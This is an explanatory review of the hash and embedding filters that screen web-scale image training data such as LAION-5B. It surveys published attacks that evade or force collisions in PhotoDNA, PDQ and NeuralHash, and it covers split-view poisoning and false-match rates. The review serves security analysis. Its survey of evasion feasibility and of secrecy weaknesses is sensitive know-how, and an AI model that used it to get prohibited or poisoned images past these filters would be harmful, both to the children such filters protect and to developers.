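# Can adversaries evade the hash and embedding filters that guard web-scale training data?

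## How training-data filters work and what an adversary might want

Developers train large image and text models on billions of items from the public web. That is too many to check by hand, so developers screen them with programs. Some compare each file with lists of known illegal files. Others use a neural network to identify what an image shows or check whether its caption fits. The case for screening is clearest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which records crimes against real children and is illegal for developers to hold in most countries.

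Engineers designed most of these filters to handle messy web data, not deliberate attacks. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, calls a filter robust if it copes with changes from normal image handling, such as scaling and compression. Security concerns whether a filter withstands someone who studies it in order to defeat it. Most published accuracy figures for image filters concern robustness, so they do not establish security.

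### The path of one image

Companies with closed models rarely publish how they assemble their training data. The best-documented pipeline belongs to LAION, a non-profit research organisation whose dataset LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion pairs of image links and captions. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on subsets of it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline, but the paper is four years old, and commercial pipelines may be quite different.

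Suppose a furniture shop puts a photograph of a chair on its website, with the alternative text "Green Apple Chair" for visitors who cannot see it. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, copies the page during one of its roughly monthly crawls. Schuhmann and colleagues searched the archive's metadata for image tags with alternative text and used a program to guess the language of each caption. At this stage, LAION had only the photograph's link and caption and had not yet examined the picture itself.

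The pipeline first checked the images themselves when about 300 small rented machines downloaded them. It discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with images that looked malicious, oversized or redundant. Then it ran CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one numerical space, and dropped every pair whose caption matched its image poorly. This step cut some 50 billion images to just under 6 billion, so most of the removals had nothing to do with safety.

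The team again used CLIP for safety filtering, removing suspected illegal content based on its output. They tagged pornographic or otherwise disturbing images but kept them in the dataset, so that each user could decide whether to exclude them. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that such filters would probably miss harmful images and remove some harmless ones. The *LAION-5B* datasheet, an appendix that documents the dataset, says that near-duplicates remain and suggests using CLIP to remove some of them.

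LAION discarded the images after checking them. Its *FAQ* explains that its datasets are indexes of links and captions, so anyone who wants to train on them must download the images again. The copy that reaches a model is therefore later than the one LAION checked, and the image may have changed in the meantime. Split-view poisoning exploits this gap. In early 2023, LAION computed fingerprints of all the original files, so downloaders can now compare each file with its fingerprint and reject any that has changed, but this protects only those who run the comparison.

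Lists of known illegal files entered the process in 2024. LAION (2024), announcing a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, reports that it compared its stored fingerprints with 16.2 million entries from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It now advises every group that builds datasets from the web to obtain such lists. A pipeline that follows this advice goes through crawling, indexing, hash matching, embedding filters, duplicate removal, download and training, in that order. The three stages between indexing and download examine content, while the download stage does so only if the developer compares fingerprints.

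### Hashes and match thresholds

The fingerprints are hashes, short strings of digits that a fixed procedure computes from a file. A cryptographic hash depends on the file's exact bytes, so changing one pixel produces an entirely different hash. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats the error rate of such hashes as negligible for telling whether two files are identical. LAION's matching in 2024 used cryptographic hashes (MD5 and SHA-1) of image files and, in part, of web addresses. The weakness of these hashes is that websites resize and recompress pictures all the time, and each new version has a new hash even though a person would see the same picture.

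A perceptual hash describes how an image looks. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the usual steps in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The program first normalises the image, typically by shrinking it to a fixed size and often by removing colour. It then extracts features, such as the brightness of each region or the strength of its edges, and quantises them, or rounds them to a small set of values, often just 0 and 1. Finally, it measures the distance between the resulting hash and others. In Ofcom's simple example, the program divides a grey picture into a grid of 25 squares and writes 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, to produce a 25-digit hash.

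As a simplified example with eight-digit hashes, suppose a listed image has the hash 10110010 and a recompressed copy has the hash 10010011. Their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ, is 2, because the third and eighth digits differ. An unrelated picture with the hash 01011000 is at distance 5 from the listed image. The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the filter flags the copy and passes the unrelated picture. With a threshold of 1, it passes both.

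A filter flags an image *x* if *d*(*H*(*x*), *h*) ≤ *ε* for some hash *h* in its list *D*, where *H* is the hash function, *d* is the distance and *ε* is the threshold.

Eight bits would be useless in practice. Of the 256 possible strings, 37 lie within distance 2 of any given one, so a random picture would match a single listed hash about one time in seven. Real functions use far longer hashes:

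- PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, records the strength of edges across the picture as 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. Steinebach reports that users mostly compare these hashes by Euclidean distance: subtract the numbers pairwise, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Two hashes that differ by 10 in all 144 places are thus 120 apart. He knows of no official threshold.
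- PDQ breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark and keeps 256 bits. The company then called Facebook released it openly in 2019. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, notes that Hamming distance is the standard measure for hashes of this type. The documentation of one implementation on pkg.go.dev gives the recommended threshold as 31 differing bits or fewer.
- NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021 for scanning photographs on their way to its cloud storage, uses a neural network to extract the features and produces only 96 bits. McKeown compares these by Hamming distance as well.

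If the bits of unrelated PDQ hashes behaved like fair coin tosses, two hashes would differ in about 128 places, and a chance difference of 31 or fewer would practically never occur. Hashes of real pictures don't fit this model as neatly. McKeown describes the general problem with two distributions, one of distances between versions of the same picture and one of distances between unrelated pictures. Where the two overlap, no threshold separates them, and every choice trades missed copies against false alarms. Ofcom adds that the right balance depends on the use, so whoever runs the filter has to choose it.

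### Embeddings and the filters built on them

A hash can show that two pictures are nearly identical, but it carries almost no information about what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two quite different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

Filters that respond to content start from an embedding, a list of numbers in which a neural network encodes an image or a text. The two versions of CLIP that LAION used produce 512 and 768 numbers per item. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their length:

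cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

In an imaginary CLIP with three numbers per embedding, the chair photograph might be (2, 1, 2) and the caption "Green Apple Chair" (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the product of the two embeddings' magnitudes, 3 × 3, gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. A caption about car insurance at (2, 1, −2) would score 1/9, or about 0.11. Schuhmann and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages, so their filter would keep the photograph with the first caption but remove it with the second.

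A safety filter feeds the same embedding to a small classifier, known as a head, which developers train to return a score between 0 and 1. The simplest head multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total, *z*, to a score with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−*z*). With weights (1, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the chair's total is 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and its score is 0.73. LAION's head is a small neural network on top of the larger CLIP model, so it has more weights than this example, but it also returns a score between 0 and 1.

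Whether an item with that score is removed depends on the policy chosen. LAION offers Re-LAION-5B in two versions. One drops an item only if it scores above 0.95 and its text also triggers a keyword filter. The stricter version, meant to exclude most pornography, drops everything above 0.45, so it would remove the chair that the first version would keep.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that a filter flags, and a false negative is a prohibited item that it passes. Evasion means deliberately causing a false negative by altering prohibited content. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited.

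Recall and precision can differ greatly when prohibited items are rare. If 100 images in a million are prohibited, and a filter flags 90 of those along with 1% of the rest, its recall is 90%. But it also flags 9,999 harmless images, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or less than 1%.

That figure would be unacceptable on a messaging service, where Steinebach warns that false positives can lead to wrongful accusations and overwhelm the people who verify reports. Wrongly deleting a harmless image from a dataset does little harm. LAION's stricter version removed 176 million items, about 3% of the original dataset, and LAION considers the result suitable for the same research. Training-data filters can therefore use thresholds that a platform could not, and error rates measured for platforms do not directly apply to them.

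These measures show how a filter performs under attack only if the test items include attacks. Researchers measure that performance with robust accuracy, the share of items that a filter still classifies correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

### Three things an adversary might want

The first possible aim is to get known prohibited content into a training set. Hash lists are meant to catch this content, and a safety classifier may catch what they miss. Even a tiny quantity can harm the developer. LAION withdrew LAION-5B for eight months after an outside researcher found links to suspected CSAM in it.

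A separate aim is data poisoning, which means placing items in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The items need not be illegal or even unpleasant. A poisoned picture of a chair can look like any other, in which case neither a hash list nor a nudity classifier is likely to flag it. Filtering by CLIP score can catch some poisoned pairs because it removes those whose caption does not fit the image, but it does not protect against poison with a plausible caption.

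The remaining aim is to get legitimate content removed. An adversary might seek a collision, in which two visibly different images have the same hash, or a near-collision, in which their hashes fall within the match threshold. Corrupting the hash list would have the same effect. Ofcom counts wrongful additions among the risks to a hash database and cites press reports that a subscription site was accused of conspiring to blacklist its rivals. Outsiders would struggle to notice wrongful entries because they cannot lawfully inspect the underlying images. The damage to a training set is probably modest unless the adversary can remove a whole category of material.

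| Filter | Prohibited content in | Poison in | Legitimate content out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash list | Stops exact copies of listed files | No bearing | Mainly through a corrupted list |
| Perceptual hash list | Stops exact and near copies of listed images | No bearing | Through collisions or a corrupted list |
| Safety classifier on embeddings | Can stop listed and new material | Only if the poison looks unsafe | Through false positives |
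| CLIP image–caption score | Little bearing: it measures fit | Stops pairs with ill-fitting captions | Drops images with poor captions |
| Duplicate removal | Leaves one copy | Limits repetition | Little bearing |
| Hash check at download | Stops files swapped after indexing | Stops files swapped after indexing | Rejects harmlessly re-saved files |

The filters in the two hash-list rows can catch only known images. Microsoft describes PhotoDNA as a way to find copies of images that someone has already identified. Even a perfect hash function will pass a picture that no analyst has seen and added to a list. Steinebach draws the same conclusion and assigns new material to AI classifiers. LAION likewise claims only that Re-LAION-5B is free of links to suspected CSAM that its partner organisations knew of in July 2024. A dataset that passes a hash-list check may still contain new abuse images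 or poisoned samples.

A hash list also works only with the hash function that produced it. Ofcom knows of no way to convert a database from one hash function to another without the original images, which the list's holder may not have kept. A developer who receives cryptographic hashes cannot turn them into perceptual ones, so cannot use them to find resized copies.

### What the adversary knows

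Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the filter. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the algorithm, its internal parameters, the threshold and any list the filter uses. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows some of these. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the filter's outputs, such as whether an item passed.

Secrecy matters because an attacker who knows a filter's parts can test a change in private before trying it on the real system. According to Ofcom, many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated require a copy of the hash function, or knowledge of at least one listed hash or the image behind it. Ofcom therefore counts keeping both the function and the list secret as a protection. It also sees a drawback, because secrecy limits public scrutiny, which could help engineers reduce ordinary errors and would make the systems easier to trust.

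Developers have settled this trade-off in different ways. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the open release of PDQ, so its algorithm is public and only the lists are secret. An attacker therefore starts with at least grey-box access. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA to eligible organisations and has never published the full design or its thresholds, although outside researchers have measured its behaviour. Apple planned to put its hash function on every phone and protect the list through what it describes as a blinded comparison against an encrypted database on the device. Ofcom considers secrets harder to keep on users' devices than on a company's own servers. That favours training-data filters, which run on the developer's machines.

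Embedding filters are often more exposed than hash lists. OpenAI has published the CLIP models that LAION used, and LAION has released its safety classifier and cut-offs, so anyone can study that filter with white-box access. A company that trains a private classifier on public CLIP embeddings reveals less, but outsiders still have grey-box access because they can study the embedding model, which is the larger part of the system. If the company publishes neither its filters nor its dataset, outsiders may not even see the filters' outputs.

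Keeping the lists secret is also meant to stop people who are looking for the material from using them as a directory. LAION took the same precaution when it removed the matched links. Owners of old copies can clean them by deleting every link absent from the new index, but these deletions include tens of millions of harmless links, so the few dangerous ones do not stand out.

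## Laboratory attacks on perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash can recognise resized copies because it changes gradually as the image changes, but an attacker can exploit the same property. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues note in *Squint Hard Enough* that where the designers of a widely used hash function have published their goals, the specification warns readers not to expect it to resist an adversary.

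Researchers have attempted both evasion and forced collisions, in which the attacker alters a harmless picture until it matches a listed hash. At PDQ's recommended threshold of 31 bits, an evading copy must differ from the listed hash in at least 32 bits, and it doesn't matter which ones. An unrelated picture differs from the listed hash in about 128 bits, so a forced collision must make nearly 100 of those bits match, which is usually harder. Raising the threshold makes evasion harder and forced collisions easier.

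### The first studies, 2020 to 2023

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) began with forced collisions under white-box access. The two Facebook researchers tested nine functions with 256-bit hashes, three conventional and six built on neural networks, on thousands of image pairs from ImageNet, a standard research collection of everyday photographs. Counting only exact collisions, they succeeded with 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the function. Unaltered pictures collided by chance at most 0.2% of the time.

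In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) studied evasion by a black-box attacker, who can obtain the hash of any image but does not know how the hash function works. They attacked 10,000 images under each of five functions, including PDQ, and failed on only one image, under one function. An altered image might still match a different entry by chance, so they also compared the altered images with a list of 100,000 images. Very few matched at reasonable thresholds.

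Jain and colleagues also tested an obvious countermeasure, adding the altered copies to the list. They made 50 altered versions of each of 100 images and found that the hashes of an image's versions differed from one another by roughly the full threshold. Listing one altered version would therefore do little to catch the others.

Struppek and colleagues studied Apple's NeuralHash with white-box access in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). They tried three evasion attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, and each changed the hash in the large majority of cases. The result is weaker than it sounds because any change to the hash counted as a success, while Apple's documents, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read them, indicate that the system would also have accepted near matches.

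None of these studies covered PhotoDNA, which most of the large platforms use. Prokos and colleagues attacked it in 2023, again assuming an attacker who sees only hashes. They tried to force collisions between 30 pairs of images. Against PDQ, they succeeded with all 30 pairs in a total of about three hours on a 72-core server. Against PhotoDNA, the attack took about four hours per pair on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The main run succeeded with 17 of the 30 pairs, and the best variant of the attack with 90%. Evading PhotoDNA took less than an hour per image.

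### From hours to minutes

Four hours per picture is an obstacle to altering thousands. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reduced that time in *Atkscopes*. They attacked PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and an older open function called pHash, assuming that the attacker knows the threshold. They evaded all four functions with all 50 test images. Forced collisions succeeded with all 50 pairs under three of the functions, and with 92% or 98% under NeuralHash, depending on how the team measured visual change.

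They then repeated the PhotoDNA test of Prokos and colleagues at the same threshold. It took half an hour on an ordinary six-core processor, and the success rate rose from 90% to 100%. Part of the speedup came from allowing more visible changes to the images, with an average alteration more than twice as large.

The effort needed to attack perceptual hashes fell the most in March 2026, when *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs equal PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images. Having this description amounts to white-box access. The paper reports success rates close or equal to 100% on a large and varied set of images for its attacks, which include evasion and forced collisions. The attacks ran in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

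Deryck and colleagues also forced collisions with identical hashes, which no threshold can separate. Earlier attacks on PhotoDNA had only brought two hashes within the matching threshold, so an operator could hope to exclude those collisions by tightening it.

The team ran its attacks on PhotoDNA itself as well as on the reconstruction. The trade publication CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

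In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (July 2026), Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues used a language model to guide an automated search for better attack programs. The attacks aimed to force collisions on 30 pairs of ImageNet images, with black-box access to the same four hash functions that Zhang and colleagues had used. The resulting programs matched or beat the success rates of earlier black-box attacks with substantially fewer queries and less distortion.

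Krylov and colleagues scored each program on a combination of success, queries and distortion. The best programs improved on the best starting point by 41% for NeuralHash, 38% for PDQ, 34% for pHash and 8% for PhotoDNA. Because a combined score can improve without many more pictures colliding, these figures are better evidence of fewer queries or less distortion than of greater success. They still suggest that attackers will need less expertise than before.

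### A dissenting result

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), however, concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are notably robust and that much of the earlier criticism was unjustified. They objected that earlier black-box studies had neglected realistic limits on queries, distortion and the distance a hash must move. They argued that an attacker without such limits may always succeed.

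The tests limited the attacker to 5,000 queries per image and to changing a typical pixel by no more than a tenth of its full range. Evasion counted only if more than 30% of the hash's bits changed, and a forced collision only if fewer than 10% of the bits still differed from the target. On 100 ImageNet images, no forced collision succeeded against PDQ, NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. The most successful evasion attack on each function worked for 1% of images under PDQ, 28% under NeuralHash and 92% under PhotoDNA.

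The last figure is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. It is slightly higher than the 90% that Madden and colleagues list for the earlier attack by Prokos and colleagues, which used six times as many queries and twice the distortion. The dissenting paper therefore describes a more efficient evasion attack on PhotoDNA than the work it criticises.

Madden and colleagues, however, counted differing bits, whereas most users of PhotoDNA compare its 144 numbers by Euclidean distance. The two measures can differ widely. For example, changing a number from 127 to 128 is a difference of only one, but it flips all eight bits. Some of the 92% might therefore not get past a real PhotoDNA filter, but the result is still poor evidence that PhotoDNA is robust.

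PDQ is where the studies really disagree, and it allows a cleaner comparison because everyone measures it in differing bits.

| Study | Goal | PDQ bits that must differ | Cost per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Evasion | More than 70, 85 or 90 | Up to 8 million queries | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | Evasion | At least 77 | Up to 5,000 queries | At most 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Evasion | More than 92 | Not given as time or queries | 100% |
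| Prokos and colleagues | Forced collision | Fewer than 90 | About 6 minutes on a server | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | Forced collision | At most 25 | Up to 5,000 queries | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forced collision | Fewer than 92 | About 4 minutes on a desktop | 100% |

The threshold does not explain the gap in evasion results, because Jain and colleagues succeeded at similar and even wider thresholds. Distortion explains part of it, since at 90 bits only 73% of the PDQ images that Jain and colleagues altered stayed within the limit that Madden and colleagues later imposed. The difference in queries probably explains most of the remaining drop, from 73% to 1%. Madden and colleagues put the earlier budget at up to eight million queries per image. Most images needed only a few per cent of that maximum, but still dozens of times more than the 5,000 queries allowed in the later study.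 The attack algorithms also differed, so this split is approximate.

A limit of 5,000 queries makes sense if the attacker has to send each one to an operator, who could notice and stop answering, but much less sense for a public function such as PDQ, which attackers can run on their own computers.

The distortion limit is also stricter than evasion requires, because it is meant to keep an altered picture looking untouched. An abuse image with visible noise still records the abuse and is still illegal to hold.

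In all the evasion studies in the table, the attacker faces a harder task than getting past a filter set to PDQ's recommended threshold. A picture that differs from the listed one in 50 bits would get past that filter, but Madden and colleagues would count it as a failed attack. Their 1% is therefore a lower bound on the evasion rate in practice, which could be much higher.

The dissenters do have a good point about forced collisions. Prokos and colleagues chose a threshold of 90 bits because no two of 157 unrelated pictures came closer than 92, and Zhang and colleagues used 92. Both thresholds are far looser than the recommended 31, so a picture that only just met them would not match in a filter set to 31. The limit of 25 bits is much closer to practice. Prokos and colleagues did reach exact PDQ collisions by running the attack for longer, but the pictures had significant visual noise.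 Forced collisions under PDQ are therefore possible, but there is much less evidence for good-looking ones at a realistic threshold than for evasion.

The 2026 results supersede Madden and colleagues' dissent for PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks because the designs were proprietary. That reason no longer holds for PhotoDNA after Deryck and colleagues' work, and it never held for PDQ. The case of NeuralHash is less clear because Apple replaced the underlying network around the end of 2023. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, nobody had yet reverse-engineered the new network, so the white-box results apply to the old version.

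The narrower finding, that attempts to force a collision within 5,000 black-box queries fail, may well hold. Krylov and colleagues reduced the number of queries, but they report their gains relative to earlier programs, which does not show how many pictures collide under the dissenters' limits.

Many specialists now agree with the critics. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter with 594 signatories on 1 December 2026, describes all widely deployed perceptual hashes as easy to circumvent and considerably less secure than their makers claimed. It adds that the signatories know of no viable alternative. The letter is not independent confirmation, since Preneel is one of its press contacts and Leblanc-Albarel signed it. It is also about scanning private messages, where a wrong match can expose an innocent person's pictures.

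### What evasion would do to a training set

The laboratory results give little reason to think that checking every downloaded image against a perceptual hash list will catch a copy prepared to evade the check. If the list misses it, whether the copy enters the training set depends on the safety classifier and the other filters.

Someone can get an altered image past a training-data filter without intending to. A person who alters an abuse image to get it past a platform's PhotoDNA check may leave it on the open web, where a crawler can find it. A training-data filter that uses the same hash function with a similar threshold will probably miss it for the same reason. None of the studies covered here measures how often that happens, but it seems more likely than a deliberate attempt to get such images into a training set.

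A dataset builder can tolerate more false positives than a platform, so one possible response to evasion attacks is a much wider threshold. Jain and colleagues estimated how many false positives wider thresholds would produce on WhatsApp, assuming 4.5 billion images a day and a list of 100,000 entries. With PDQ, the filter would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at a threshold of 70 bits, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90.

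Even the first figure is alarming for a messaging service. For a dataset builder, 130 million out of 4.5 billion is about 3%, roughly the share that LAION removed in the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B. A wider threshold forces larger alterations, some of which may become visible, but the attack still succeeded at 90 bits, where the filter would discard more than a third of all images.

Longer hash lists produce more false positives. When Jain and colleagues increased the list from 100,000 to 500,000 entries, PDQ's false positive rate at 70 bits rose about fivefold, to 0.11%. Child-protection bodies hold millions of hashes, so a developer who uses a full list would have to choose a narrower threshold than one based on these figures, or accept much larger losses.

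### What a forced collision would do

Forced collisions worry critics of message scanning because an innocent person could receive a harmless-looking picture that triggers a report. Prokos and colleagues note that platforms limit the damage by having people check alleged matches. A training-data filter that processes billions of images is more likely to delete a match without anyone looking at it. The collision would then go unnoticed, but it would remove only one picture from the dataset.

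An attacker would need a lot of computing time to remove enough material to matter. Zhang and colleagues needed half an hour per picture for PhotoDNA, and at that rate one desktop computer would take 57 years to process a million pictures. At one minute per picture, which is within the range that Deryck and colleagues report, a laptop would take just under two years. Many machines could share the work, but a million pictures is less than 0.02% of LAION-5B.

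The attacker would also be altering the wrong copies. Changing the hash of their own copy doesn't affect those on other people's websites, which keep their original hashes and still pass the filter.

The exception is a hash list corrupted by an entry whose hash equals that of a harmless picture, a case Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe. The filter would then flag every copy of the harmless picture, so one bad entry could remove a widely copied photograph from every dataset that uses the list. It could not remove a whole subject, because other photographs of the same thing have different hashes. For training data, evasion is therefore a much more serious problem than false matches.

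### Does secrecy protect the filter?

Operators reply that real attackers lack the access that the researchers had. Organizations that hold hash lists require their partners by contract to keep the lists confidential, and Microsoft requires users of PhotoDNA to sign non-disclosure agreements. Prokos and colleagues add that the terms of Microsoft's cloud service strictly limit an adversary's access to the algorithm, the lists and even the scan results. They accept that such measures have historically reduced the impact of attacks on filters that run on a company's own servers, as training-data filters do.

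The reply covers three separate secrets, and they are not equally useful.

The secrecy of the hash function is the weakest of these protections. Facebook published PDQ, and NeuralHash is present on Apple's devices. PhotoDNA stayed secret longest, but Deryck and colleagues show that outsiders can now reconstruct its behaviour closely enough to defeat it. Microsoft continues to update PhotoDNA, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, so a future version could regain some secrecy. But a version that produced different hashes would make existing hash lists out of date.

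Keeping the threshold secret helps a little more. Jain and colleagues argue that attackers can estimate it, because distances between unrelated pictures follow a similar pattern across collections, and a threshold far into that range would flag too many innocent images. But these estimates are rough. From the same 157 pictures, Prokos and colleagues derived a PhotoDNA threshold of about 1,800, while Zhang and colleagues derived one of about 3,855. The difference hardly matters for evasion, since the attack by Zhang and colleagues exceeded the higher threshold with every image. An evader who is unsure of the threshold may have to accept some loss of image quality. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for an attacker who wants a near-collision, although the threshold is irrelevant if the collision is exact.

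The hash list is the most closely guarded part of the system, but its secrecy protects mainly against forced collisions, which are a lesser threat than evasion. An attacker needs a listed hash, or the image behind it, to force a collision. Evasion requires only the prohibited picture, which anyone trying to smuggle it in already has. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the picture is on the list.

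The operators' reply tends to leave out a fourth kind of secrecy, withholding the function's output, which may be the most valuable kind for training data. Every black-box attack requires some response from the function. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain as many hashes as needed, which is plausible for software on the attacker's own phone. Hao, Luo and colleagues designed black-box evasion attacks on image search based on perceptual hashing, and a search engine necessarily returns results. A private training pipeline returns nothing, so if it also used a hash function that no outsider could run, the attacker would get no feedback and none of the success rates above would apply.

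Few developers can take advantage of this, because using the lists that child-protection bodies hold requires using those bodies' hash functions, which attackers have been able to study for years. Secrecy therefore makes attacks somewhat harder and deters people with little skill, but it is not a good reason to disregard the laboratory results. Researchers who design hardened hashes increasingly assume that secrecy will fail. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), for example, includes tests against attackers with white-box access.

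### Harmless pictures and missing pipelines

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet because researchers cannot lawfully collect abuse images to experiment on. Jain and colleagues also discarded pictures containing faces to protect privacy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM to help check their results, but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper.

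The substitution probably does not seriously weaken the evidence on evasion. Conventional functions such as PDQ and PhotoDNA work on patterns of brightness and edges, whatever the picture depicts, and the attacks succeeded across very mixed collections of images. The results on forced collisions are harder to extrapolate. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that unaltered photographs of faces sometimes collide by accident, so the subject of a picture can affect how close its hash is to others.

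The experiments also use stand-ins for the real lists and thresholds. Jain and colleagues used random ImageNet pictures as their list of prohibited images. PhotoDNA's thresholds are secret, so every success rate for evading it depends on a researcher's estimate of the thresholds an operator would choose.

A larger limitation is that these experiments don't test whether an altered picture would reach a training set. An attack succeeds once the picture's hash falls on the desired side of the threshold. On the web, a site may shrink or recompress the picture before a crawler reaches it, which might or might not undo the alteration. The crawler may never find the page, or a caption check like LAION's may drop the picture for an unrelated reason. Any picture that remains must still pass the safety classifier.

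## How often hash matching errs on unaltered images

Hash filters make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, which limits what anyone can claim about adversaries. If a filter misses 1% of the resized copies of listed pictures on the web, a person who wants to get one of those copies into a training set has a 1% chance without altering it, and deliberate evasion can only raise that chance.

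The rate of false matches limits how far an operator can widen the match threshold to catch more copies.

### False matches among 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel produced the most detailed independent figures for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash by hashing six sets of 202,599 pictures each. One set had no people in it, another contained celebrity portraits from the standard research collection CelebA, and the other four contained blurred versions of those portraits. The researchers chose faces because abuse images often contain them.

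They compared the pictures within each set and inspected the matches to see whether the pictures looked alike. When they could not decide, they counted the match as correct, so their counts of false matches are, if anything, too low. Each set contains about 20.5 billion pairs (202,599 × 202,598 / 2).

The pictures without people produced no false matches under either function. Among the unblurred portraits, NeuralHash produced identical hashes for 12 pairs of visibly different faces, and the first such pair appeared after about 2^16 (roughly 70,000) hashes. Heavy blurring, which removes much of what distinguishes one face from another, raised the number of collisions to 270.

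PhotoDNA's long hashes make exact collisions between different pictures very unlikely, so the test measured the Euclidean distance between hashes. It used thresholds of 150 and 175, the ends of the range that earlier research had recommended. There was 1 false match at 150 and 32 at 175. The hashes of the two most similar different faces were 144 apart.

Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results. The newer version did no better than the older one, producing 12 collisions among unblurred faces and more collisions than the older version among blurred faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who have been in discussions with Microsoft, say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use.

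### Why 96 bits were not enough

A 96-bit hash has 2^96 possible values, so 70,000 pictures should be far too few to produce a collision. The standard estimate comes from the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair might match. Similarly, *N* hashes form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If all 2^*n* values of an *n*-bit hash are equally likely, each pair collides with probability 1/2^*n*, and the first collision becomes likely at around 2^(*n*/2) hashes. This threshold, called the birthday bound, is 2^48 for a 96-bit hash, or about 280 trillion hashes.

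The bound assumes that each bit is 1 in half of all pictures and that the bits are independent. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, two hashes agree on it with probability *p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)². That is 0.5 for a fair bit but 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of pictures. With a four-bit hash, two pictures would collide 6% of the time if the bits were fair and 21% if all four were that uneven.

Dependence between bits has a similar effect. If the second bit of a four-bit hash always matched the first and the fourth always matched the third, the hash could take only four values, and two hashes with fair bits would collide a quarter of the time.

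Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for both problems in 30,000 NeuralHash values from each set. For pictures without people, each bit was 1 in 35% to 65% of the hashes. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. They calculated that this unevenness alone lowers the number of hashes expected before the first collision from 2^48 to 2^43.5, still far above the 2^16 they observed.

Dependence between bits probably explains most of the rest. Two independent fair bits should agree about half the time. Among faces, 14% of pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% among pictures without people. Portraits have a common layout, so it makes sense that their hash bits vary together. NeuralHash produced as many collisions on faces as an ideal hash of about 31 bits would. PhotoDNA has 1,152 bits but performed like an ideal hash of 34 bits at a threshold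 of 150 and 29 bits at 175, partly because a threshold accepts many different hashes as matches.

The average distance between hashes is a poor guide to the rare close pairs that cause false matches. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others. PDQ's distances averaged 128 bits with a standard deviation of 8.2, almost exactly what random hashes would give. Yet the closest pair was only 10 bits apart, well within the recommended threshold of 31. That pair may have been two copies of one photograph, since the team had removed only byte-identical files.

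### How many copies slip through

CelebA contains at least 4,629 pictures that duplicate or closely resemble another. PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of them at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175. NeuralHash missed 64.7% in the unblurred set and between 47% and 77% across all the face sets. The NeuralHash figures treat anything short of an exact match as a miss, so they overstate what Apple's more tolerant system would have missed and are not comparable with the PhotoDNA figures.

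The PhotoDNA figures are probably also too high, at least if the goal is to find copies, because the near-identical pictures include separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which a hash list is not meant to match.

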